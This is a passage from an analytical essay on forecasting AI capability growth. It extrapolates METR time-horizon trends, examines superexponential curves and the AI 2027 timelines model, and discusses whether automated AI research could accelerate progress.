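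Alexander treats the rule as a fallback and prefers a model of what produces the trend. Some people reject such models and still expect progress to stop soon. He argues that if they regard AI as a black box, they should explain why they expect anything other than what the rule predicts.

### Abilities, inputs and mechanisms

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that extending a steady line for another year or two often works. But in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI, they object that people rarely want to know the height of the line itself. Yudkowsky makes the same point in his remark about Pachocki's losses. The two apply it to AI's ability to kill everyone, and they don't try to predict from a graph when AI will gain that ability.

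This objection applies fully to the loss and the ECI, but only partly to the time horizon, whose values describe tasks a reader can picture. People still disagree about what a given horizon would make possible. Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), guessed that about two years would separate AI that completes month-long benchmark tasks 80% of the time from AI that fully automates research engineering. An error of a year in that guess shifts the final date as much as a large error in the slope would.

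There may be no trend line to extend for abilities that AI doesn't have yet. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points out that a straight line through the very low scores of early 2025 on robotics or remote work might put success decades or centuries away. Erdil considers this absurd because benchmark scores don't rise linearly. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of important AI capabilities didn't include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics.

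Erdil would start from the human brain instead. The brain shows that some learning algorithm can do these tasks with a known amount of computing, but not how much computing it takes to find that algorithm. Erdil puts that amount between what researchers have already spent, perhaps 10^30 operations, and an upper limit of 10^45 based on evolution, and treats every factor of ten in between as equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those 15 factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. This method can produce a forecast where no trend exists, but the even spread over 15 factors of ten is an assumption, with no more evidence behind it than the assumption that a trend line will stay straight for another ten years.

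A line can also bend because its inputs stop growing. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) argues that companies cannot keep buying chips at the current pace much past 2030, when continuing would cost trillions of dollars. The post expected the fast trend since 2024 to slow sooner. If that trend came from scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, it should return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizeable part of the compute budget. The earlier gains would remain, since two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months.

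How much a compute slowdown would flatten the line depends on how much algorithmic progress itself relies on compute. In the earlier example with separate growth rates, the line kept 56% of its slope when compute stopped growing, because algorithms went on improving. Becker, Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin instead modelled a case in which all algorithmic progress ultimately depends on compute for experiments, so the remaining slope would fade too. Becker regards that assumption as perhaps too strong and now expects remarkable milestones to arrive before any slowdown takes effect, because AI is advancing so fast, though this expectation also relies on extrapolating the line.

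Moore's law shows what a mechanism can add. In one common form, it is a straight line on a log axis, with the cost of a transistor halving every year or two. Wright's law replaces dates with cumulative production *Q*:

cost = kQ^(−w)

where *k* is a constant and *w* sets how quickly makers learn. If production grows exponentially, the cost also falls exponentially with time, and the two laws give the same forecast. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, and that production doubles every two years. If doublings start to take four years, Moore's line continues as before, while Wright's law immediately gives half the rate of decline.

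AI forecasters have parts of such a model. They can estimate how quickly data centres will be built and budgets will grow, so they might see a bend caused by money or electricity a year or more ahead. They have much less information about the next training method, so they probably would not foresee a bend caused by a new method like the reasoning models of 2024.

### From seven months to 3.6

People who agree to extend the line must still choose which stretch of data to take the slope from, and METR's published doubling times show how much that choice matters. The last column starts from the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and projects one year ahead.

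| Date of estimate | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3-fold | 40 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 44 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 83 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 206 hours |

The three estimates from January 2026 were published on the same day, yet their one-year forecasts differ almost fivefold. The long-run doubling time had fallen only from 212 days to 196 in the ten months since METR's first estimate, so most of the difference between the slow and fast figures comes from the fit's start date. Even the long-run figure mixes two sets of tasks, because METR (2026) did not re-estimate models from before 2023 on the enlarged suite.

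Forecasters chose different growth rates to extrapolate. In August 2025, Greenblatt calculated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far, compared with a historical 210. The 2025 figure is faster partly because it counts o3 in the year of its release, although OpenAI had announced it the previous December. Greenblatt thought o3 might have been a one-time bump, with progress since then closer to the historical rate, and settled on a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years. Five months later, *METR Time Horizons* averaged METR's two fastest estimates of the doubling time, roughly three and four months, and put growth at ten times a year.

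METR's estimate of the doubling time in November 2026 was 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold growth a year. It shows no sign of the expected return to seven months, though a change in the latest few models would have only a gradual effect on a line fitted to several years of them. That month, in METR's end-of-year capability update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities AI needs for AI research were growing fast and had become harder to measure. This difficulty weakens any estimate of the speed, because the newest models affect a recent slope the most and are measured the least reliably.

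### From 12 hours to a working month

METR's first paper used a working month of 167 hours as its milestone. From 12 hours, that is

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8 doublings.

At seven months per doubling, this takes about 27 months, so a model released in April 2028 would reach it. At 3.6 months, it takes about 14 months, moving the date up to March 2027. METR's own extrapolation in March 2025 put the milestone between late 2028 and early 2031.

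The starting point is almost as uncertain as the slope. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so reaching the milestone could take from 1.3 to 5.0 doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the milestone could fall anywhere from mid-2026 to August 2027, a spread of 13 months. Changing the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 also moves the central date by 13 months. With a doubling time of seven months, the uncertainty in the starting point alone spreads the dates over about 25 months.

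*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times, which METR's method treats as exact even when only a few people attempted a task or nobody succeeded. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the completion times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

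A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the forecast date by about eight months at the slow rate or four at the fast one, whether the milestone is a week of work or a year. An error in the doubling time moves the date more for milestones that are more doublings away. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis could not test whether METR had assigned its stronger professionals to the harder tasks. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, recent horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

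The projected date also depends on which success rate the milestone requires. Horizons at 80% success have typically been four to six times shorter than at 50%, a gap of 2.0 to 2.6 doublings. If that gap holds, models would reach 80% success on month-long tasks later than 50% success, by 14 to 18 months at the slow doubling rate and seven to nine months at the fast one.

The tasks at an extrapolated milestone may differ in kind from the tasks used to fit the line. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, observes that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to split between several people, because each step depends on everything before it. A month of software work is quite easy to divide, and a project that takes years of labour nearly always has to be divided. An AI with a one-week horizon might therefore need little more than good project management to reach a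 one-month horizon. Cotra doubts that dividing the work would succeed completely, because workers on a big project benefit from understanding the whole. If it works even fairly well, later doublings of the horizon would be easier than the ones used to fit the line.

### How fast forecast errors grow

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how quickly this kind of forecast goes wrong in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), and tested the result on the past costs of 53 technologies. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of the plotted quantity changes every year by a constant amount plus a random shock with variance σ². The forecaster estimates the constant amount from *m* past changes and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is

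σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, which add a variance of σ² in each of the τ years. The second comes from error in the slope. The slope is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is σ²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies its error by τ and its variance by τ². Future shocks contribute more to the variance until the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, after which the slope error contributes more.

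The table gives the typical error (one standard deviation) for a forecaster who uses seven years of data and for one who uses two. It assumes that a typical yearly shock is half a doubling.

| Years ahead | Seven years of data | Two years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 doublings, a factor of 1.4 | 0.6 doublings, a factor of 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 doublings, a factor of 1.7 | 1.0 doublings, a factor of 2.0 |
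| 5 | 1.5 doublings, a factor of 2.8 | 2.1 doublings, a factor of 4.3 |

A forecast of 100 hours two years from now, based on two years of data, would thus have a typical range of 50 to 200 hours, and about a third of outcomes would fall outside that range.

Under this formula, more data always improve the forecast, but only because the model assumes that the underlying slope never changes. If the slope did change in 2024, the seven-year line is biased, and adding older data can't remove that bias. With the same half-doubling shocks, the seven-year line gives the better forecast only if its slope is within about 0.3 doublings a year of the current one. METR's January lines starting in 2019 and 2024 rose by 1.9 and 4.1 doublings a year, a difference of 2.2. Unless the yearly shocks are several times larger than assumed here, the shorter stretch is the better guide to the current pace, though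 neither stretch shows how long that pace will last.

Real errors will usually be larger than those in the table. Farmer and Lafond's full model gives larger errors because it lets part of one year's shock carry over into the next, and METR's measurement error adds to them. The formula also assumes that every surprise is a shock to the same process, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the process ends.

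### Checking forecasts against results

Long extrapolations of AI progress had a poor record before the current charts existed. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Erdil recounts that extending their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. This amounted to drawing a straight line on a linear axis that measured the share of the distance covered. Within a few years, deep learning overturned many of the assumptions behind such forecasts.

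Ajeya Cotra's forecast is a cleaner test because she specified the measure, the date and the uncertainty in advance. As of 14 January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

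Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about three weeks later, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. On a log axis, that increase is more than half the growth Cotra had expected for the whole year. By early March, Cotra considered 24 hours much too low and guessed that the true year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

The original forecast had stayed close to the long-run slope. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's horizon with a four-month doubling time, which was already under discussion in 2025, would have given about 47 hours by the end of December, above Cotra's 80th percentile. The 89-day doubling time that METR published two weeks after the forecast would have given about 110 hours, close to the revised guess. Cotra's main error was therefore giving the recent data too little weight.

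One measurement with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is weak grounds for such a large revision. The lower end is barely above Opus 4.5's horizon. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* also noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was almost on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, so the surprise was mainly in the 50% horizon. Cotra gave other reasons for the revision. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, though it solved only four reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. And even at the slow rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 35 hours by the end of December.

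The forecast was well specified in January, but by the spring nobody could check it on the METR chart it was about, because METR considers its suite's measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time predicted somewhat better than the long-run trend line. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025 and allowing for the enlarged task suite, it gives a time horizon of about 7.5 hours for February 2026. That is below METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 but within its confidence interval. Greenblatt had also lowered the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, because the first eight months of 2025 had brought no large jump in AI capability.

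The sceptics of 2025 fared worse. The LessWrong post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* objected that METR's line had few points, that it mixed older models with reasoning models, and that the older kind seemed to have plateaued around 2023 at tasks lasting a few minutes. It added that METR's own extrapolation reached month-long tasks only between late 2028 and early 2031. If inventing important ideas takes a person between a month and the length of a doctorate, the line implied human-level AI between about mid-2030 and 2040, and did not support predictions of superintelligence before 2030.

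In 2026, the sceptic added a note at the top of the post saying "It looks like I was wrong!" without specifying which claims were wrong. The post's arithmetic was correct for a seven-month doubling time, and its complaint about too few data points was fair. But the sceptic had also written in the comments that progress seemed to be slowing and might stall, and the models METR tested later scored above the trend line.

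All of these forecasts concern one measure during about a year and a half of unusually fast growth, so their errors are not independent. Even so, they fit poorly with the simplest form of the second premise. The long-run line was more accurate than the sceptics who expected a stall, but then proved less accurate than the steeper line through recent models, and people who extend straight lines can claim either one. Even forecasters whose models allowed for faster growth than any straight line were surprised. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "very unexpected".

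## Curves that speed up and reach infinity at a fixed date

Lifland and Halstead belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within three years. One of the curves behind the scenario was superexponential. Each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

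### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

Suppose the first doubling takes *d* months, and each later one takes a fraction *q* of the time of the one before. The first *n* doublings then take

d(1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1)) = d(1 − q^n) / (1 − q).

If *q* is less than 1, q^n shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so infinitely many doublings take d/(1 − q) months. With a first doubling of 4 months and *q* = 0.9, that is 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The first ten doublings take 26 months, the next ten take 9, and all the rest together take 5.

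Solving for the horizon *h* at time *t* gives

h = h₀(1 − t/T)^(−k),

where *h₀* is the starting horizon, *T* is d/(1 − q) and *k* is −ln 2/ln q, or about 6.6 when *q* is 0.9. The ordinary hyperbola is the case where *k* is 1.

The table shows how many months the horizon takes to reach each length, assuming it starts at 12 hours and takes four months to double the first time.

| Each doubling is shorter by | One working month | One working year | 1,000 working years | Infinity |
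|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 15 | 30 | 69 | Never |
| 5% | 14 | 25 | 47 | 80 |
| 10% | 13 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| 15% | 12 | 19 | 25 | 27 |

The choice between 5% and 15% moves the date of infinity by 53 months but the one-month milestone by only two months. An error of a factor of two in the starting horizon would move that milestone by about four months. The percentage therefore has hardly any visible effect on the part of the curve that anyone can measure soon, even though it sets the date of infinity.

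Growth can also speed up forever without reaching infinity on any date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the quantity would be growing by 240% a month after two years, but it would still be finite on every date.

People who use these curves often merge three claims that each need their own evidence: that the time horizon must become infinite on its own scale, that AI's ability will grow without limit, and that the data already show such a curve.

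### Why a time horizon could become infinite

Kwa and colleagues argued in an appendix to METR's first paper that an AI system's horizon could be infinite. If a system could do every task that human experts can do, however long, with a success rate of at least 50%, its success rate would not fall below 50% at any task length, so its 50% horizon would be infinite. An exponential is finite on every date, so if anyone ever builds such a system, the trend must at some point exceed an exponential.

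That point could come very late, with the horizon following its exponential until the day before the system's release and then jumping. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect the next doubling to take less time than the last. Kwa and colleagues also note that an infinite horizon wouldn't mean unlimited ability. A system that succeeds half the time at anything an expert could do might have only an expert's skill and the ability to keep working through very long tasks.

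A system as good as people might not have an infinite horizon, because people also fail more often at longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* extrapolates the success rates of METR's human testers and finds that they would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks. The post therefore proposes measuring the longest task at which an AI model is more reliable than those testers. For GPT-5 this was 4.5 hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. Across all the models, the new measure doubled every 1.9 months, and the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months.

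The difference follows from the equations. Write the log-odds of success on a task of length *t* as a − b log t for the model and A − B log t for people. The two horizons are then

50% horizon: log t = a / b

human-relative horizon: log t = (a − A) / (b − B).

The 50% horizon becomes infinite only if *b* falls to zero, meaning that longer tasks are no harder for the model than shorter ones. The human-relative horizon becomes infinite once *b* falls to *B*, provided that *a* is above *A*. The model then beats people at every task length, even if both do badly on long tasks.

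In the post's comparison of an exponential with a hyperbola, the hyperbola got 99% of the statistical weight for the human-relative horizon and 45% for METR's own 50% horizon. According to the post, these weights depend heavily on which models are included, and the comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. The slopes are another weakness. Giving every model the same *b* best predicts METR's data, which suggests that much of the variation between models' slopes is noise. If *b* stayed constant and *B* were 72% of *b*, the human-relative horizon would double every 1.9 months and never become infinite.

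According to the post's addendum, Claude Opus 4.5 had effectively caught up with the human slope by late 2025, so its human-relative horizon was close to infinite. METR put the same model's 50% horizon at under five hours. The human testers also had little incentive to finish long tasks, which made them easier to beat. One measure of AI can evidently reach infinity while the others behave normally, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same point about METR's horizon.

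### AI research that speeds itself up

AI research done by AI is the usual candidate for what could keep driving ability itself to grow without limit. Better systems would find improvements faster and so produce still better systems. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether this could happen with a fixed supply of computer chips. Their answer depends on the returns to software research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles.

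Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the amount of research done per month. The next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but the work goes twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If *r* is 1.18, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the curve reaches infinity after ten times its first doubling time. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last and progress slows down. Whether there is an explosion thus depends on a fairly small difference in *r*, which nobody has measured well.

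The calculation also assumes that research can go as fast as the AI thinks. Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles to this: finding better algorithms may require ever more computing power, and new systems take time to train. Training time would be enough to prevent a true infinity. If training a new generation never took less than a week, there could be at most 52 generations in a year, and a finite number of finite improvements has a finite total. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that infinite growth requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

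No physical quantity will become infinite, so what matters in practice is how far the curve would rise before something slowed it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that frictions usually bend such growth into an S-shape long before the date when it would reach infinity, but that nobody knows where they would set in for AI research. Before levelling off, the curve could still cover what would be many years of progress at the ordinary pace.

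### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the model that supported the scenario's dates. It estimated when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do their programming far faster and more cheaply than people. One of its two methods extended METR's 80% time horizon from a starting value of 15 minutes, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. This method gave the exponential and the superexponential a probability of about 40% each.

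If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, that horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, or around January 2029. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks and Lifland thought ten years, but the curve reaches these thresholds only eight months apart, after 29 and 37 months. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, they would be 28 months apart.

They gave several reasons for the shape. One was that METR's horizons had recently grown faster. Another was that going from week-long tasks to year-long ones might be about half as hard as going from hour-long tasks to week-long ones, because longer tasks need few new skills. This resembles Cotra's point about dividing up large projects. They also mentioned the infinite-horizon argument, but weren't sure it applied, since METR grades success in absolute terms and even people succeed less often at longer tasks.

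The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model in June 2025, objecting mainly to the curve's form. The curve reaches infinity after a time equal to the first doubling time divided by the rate of shrinkage, whatever the starting horizon. When a reader of the model's code changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. For dates after the infinity, the formula returns complex numbers. The original version also treated the 10% shrinkage as certain, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model.

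Titotal also found that the model counted acceleration twice. It added a speed-up from AI helping with research to either curve, so even the "exponential" was superexponential. Run backwards, this part of the model implied that research in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was 3% to 30%. With both effects included, the central superexponential curve didn't match METR's past data. A graph that the group shared widely matched better, but it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and wasn't produced by the model.

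Using METR's horizons, titotal fitted two different superexponentials, each with three parameters. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Later data haven't settled whether the trend is superexponential. For February 2026, the group's superexponential gives an 80% horizon of 78 minutes, before any research speed-up, and the exponential with the same initial doubling time gives 70 minutes. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released at about that time, was a little over an hour. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, including a hyperbola, didn't single out a shape either.

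### How the group changed its dates

Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. He disagreed about method but accepted several criticisms. He dropped one of the arguments for the curve, agreed that the shared graph did not represent the model, and released a version in which the 10% was uncertain.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the whole model in December. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The forecast still depended heavily on how much easier each doubling of the horizon gets. When a commenter on titotal's critique set that parameter so that the horizon grew exponentially with effective compute, the date for automated coding moved to 2042.

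In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, then brought his median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward by a similar amount. The group shortened its forecasts slightly in August. Over about a year, its dates moved several years later and then part of the way back. Most of the shift to later dates came from changed assumptions about research speed-ups that nobody had yet measured.

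### Two forecasts from November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic seemed to provide that measurement. Cotra responded the next day. She estimates a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work and expects better models to raise that estimate further. She writes that if the acceleration compounds this way, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption of compounding, which the doubled pace alone doesn't establish. Ideas get harder to find, as Cotra accepts, so progress could follow a straight line even as researchers got more and more help from AI. The line would curve upwards only if that help grew faster than the difficulty of finding the remaining ideas.

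The AI Futures Project's update followed four days later. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, about five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", at which point a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Several methods gave these dates:

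| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of how much faster Anthropic staff say they work | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the extra research speed gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
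| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

All the update's forecasters now think the researcher milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who then expected the fastest progress, gave the researcher milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

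The forecast of 2027 or 2028 assumes that the recent pace will hold and that the level needed for a superhuman researcher is close to the group's estimate. It doesn't require a curve that reaches infinity, because the first three methods don't account for any further speed-up from automation.

The February date relies much more on the 1.7, which depends on METR's 80% guess for AI's share of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess. Before the assessment, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance even in the fastest version of the group's model, so keeping only the runs that match it leaves only extreme ones. A measurement this uncertain would normally move a forecast only part of the way towards the measured value. Suppose a model's predictions centre on 1.25, with 4% of them above 1.7, and the measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.3. The combined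 estimate is then about 1.4. Using the full 1.7 makes sense only if the old model deserves little trust, and the group was indeed trying to work out where it had gone wrong.

Adding a second condition, that AI's contribution was a factor of 1.2 in May, makes the forecast slower because it rules out many of the fastest-accelerating runs. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

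### Is the loop strong enough?

The technologist Ramez Naam argued against an intelligence explosion in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), six weeks before METR's assessment appeared. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but he estimates that this feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest model of a loop this weak, each improvement leads to another that is a tenth to a fifth as large. At a fifth, the total levels off at 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 times the original improvement.

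Naam's reasons include diminishing returns, ideas that get harder to find, and a need for exponentially more resources to keep up the pace. He also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment weakens that argument, though a single doubling of the pace at one company isn't runaway acceleration. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

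Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, challenges the inference from METR's figures to the November forecasts. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. In one model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments.

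Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers seven to twelve times faster. Under the same model, a company with a sevenfold speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. When OpenAI asked its own staff, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That figure leaves out the speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided, but that speed-up would have to be very large to close the gap. METR studied only AI research, and even completely automating it might not lead straight to AI that beats experts at everything, because other fields may need data that are slow to collect.

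In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model that ties all algorithmic progress to compute, which excludes an explosion driven by software alone. Using OpenAI's projection of its own computing power, they find that AI would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. Their model assumes what Naam tries to show, so its result isn't evidence for Naam's conclusion.

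*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the forecast that AI will soon automate AI research from the forecast that progress will then keep accelerating. METR's findings strongly support the first. To assess the second, Davidson examines a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first link now looks much stronger than he had thought, and the other two look slightly stronger. Progress at Anthropic sped up although training compute grew no faster than before, which is evidence against the view that labour hardly matters without more compute. But compute might still limit a much larger speed-up, and Davidson concludes that the evidence "could still go either way".

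Another year of AECI scores could narrow this down. Anthropic's line has been rising by about 29 points a year. At that pace it would gain another 29 by late 2027, but if the pace doubled steadily over the year, it would gain 42. After six months the two paths would differ by only 3 points, a gap that one unusually strong or weak model could explain. After twelve months they would differ by 13, provided that the benchmarks could still measure models that strong.

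## From the plotted quantity to real work

A benchmark that still distinguishes the strongest models may be a poor guide to how useful they are at work. METR's tasks mostly have clear goals and automatic scoring, while real jobs involve vague instructions, old code and colleagues who want different things. Critics therefore argue that the time horizon overstates what AI can do for an employer. A common reply is that this hardly matters to a forecast, because overstating by a constant factor shifts the line on a log axis without changing its slope.

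### Why a constant error is only a delay

Suppose that AI's horizon on real work is its benchmark horizon *h* divided by a constant *K*. Then

log₂(h / K) = log₂ h − log₂ K,

so the line for real work is parallel to the benchmark's line and log₂ K doublings below it. If the doubling time is *d*, real work reaches every milestone later than the benchmark by

delay = d × log₂ K.

An overstatement by a factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. A factor of 100 is 27 months. The same overstatement matters less when progress is faster, since a factor of 10 took almost two years at METR's original seven-month doubling time.

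Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that the lines are parallel. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. However, no task had more than 8 of the 16 features, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

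The reply fails if *K* grows. In this invented case, the horizon starts at 10 hours on the benchmark and 1 hour on real work. The table shows how many months each takes to reach a milestone.

| Milestone | Benchmark, doubling every 4 months | Real work, doubling every 4 months | Real work, doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 8 | 21 | 43 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 16 | 30 | 59 |
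| One working year (2,000 hours) | 31 | 44 | 88 |

Real work is always 13 months behind the plotted quantity if the slopes are equal. If they differ, the delay is 35 months for the first milestone and 57 for the last, so no single correction works for every milestone.

The ratio of the benchmark horizon to the real-work horizon might grow because longer tasks differ more from their benchmark versions. A two-hour repair may need little beyond the code, while a two-month project depends on decisions nobody wrote down. If each doubling of the real-work horizon required the benchmark horizon to quadruple, the real-work horizon would grow half as fast on a log axis.

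### Horizons of minutes inside OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the ratio is large and growing. He compared horizons inferred from the ECI with two sets of data on how AI performs inside the companies that build it, one from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and the other from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. All the horizons are for 80% success.

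| Horizon compared with the companies' own data | Ratio to OpenAI's | Ratio to Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the ECI, for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Inferred from the ECI, for the frontier on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The frontier horizon in the last row is 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

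A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. If the ratio stayed at 33, it would take OpenAI's agents until spring 2028 to reach, on real research, the horizon that the ECI implied for them in autumn 2026. That is a long delay for anyone planning for 2027, but it would not change the direction of the forecast.

Naam rejects this reading because the gap seems to be widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of the METR chart would predict. Four months is a short period for such a test. At 3.6 months per doubling, the benchmark horizon grows by a factor of 2.2 in that time, so the ratio between the two horizons would only about double even if the internal one did not grow at all. That change is no bigger than METR's usual error on a single horizon.

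### What could produce a ratio of 33

The inferred horizon is the first number to check, because METR's suite could not reliably measure the strongest models of the summer. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, each doubling of the 50% horizon corresponded to about 4 ECI points. A 2-point error in a model's ECI would therefore change its inferred horizon by a factor of only 1.4.

The 80% horizon is harder to infer. METR put it at a little over an hour for Opus 4.6 in February. To reach 26.7 hours by September, it would have had to double more than four times in seven months, or about every month and a half. If it had doubled every 3.6 months instead, it would have been a little over four hours in September, and the frontier would have been just over 20 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133 times. The summer's best models may have been above trend, and METR's standard fit may understate recent 80%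 horizons by half, but 26.7 hours still looks high.

Two of the three objections Naam lists from critics are that the ECI might not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies. Such a lead would explain only part of the ratio in his figures, because switching from the frontier to matching models reduces it by a factor of about four, from 133 to 33 for OpenAI and from 177 to 41 for Google.

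The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible, which would shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers give agents are impossible, perhaps because the data they need don't exist. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent would then have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With METR's typical slope, where each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, the measured 80% horizon would be five times shorter and the 50% horizon 1.5 times shorter. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even an agent that completed every possible task would succeed at only 80% overall.

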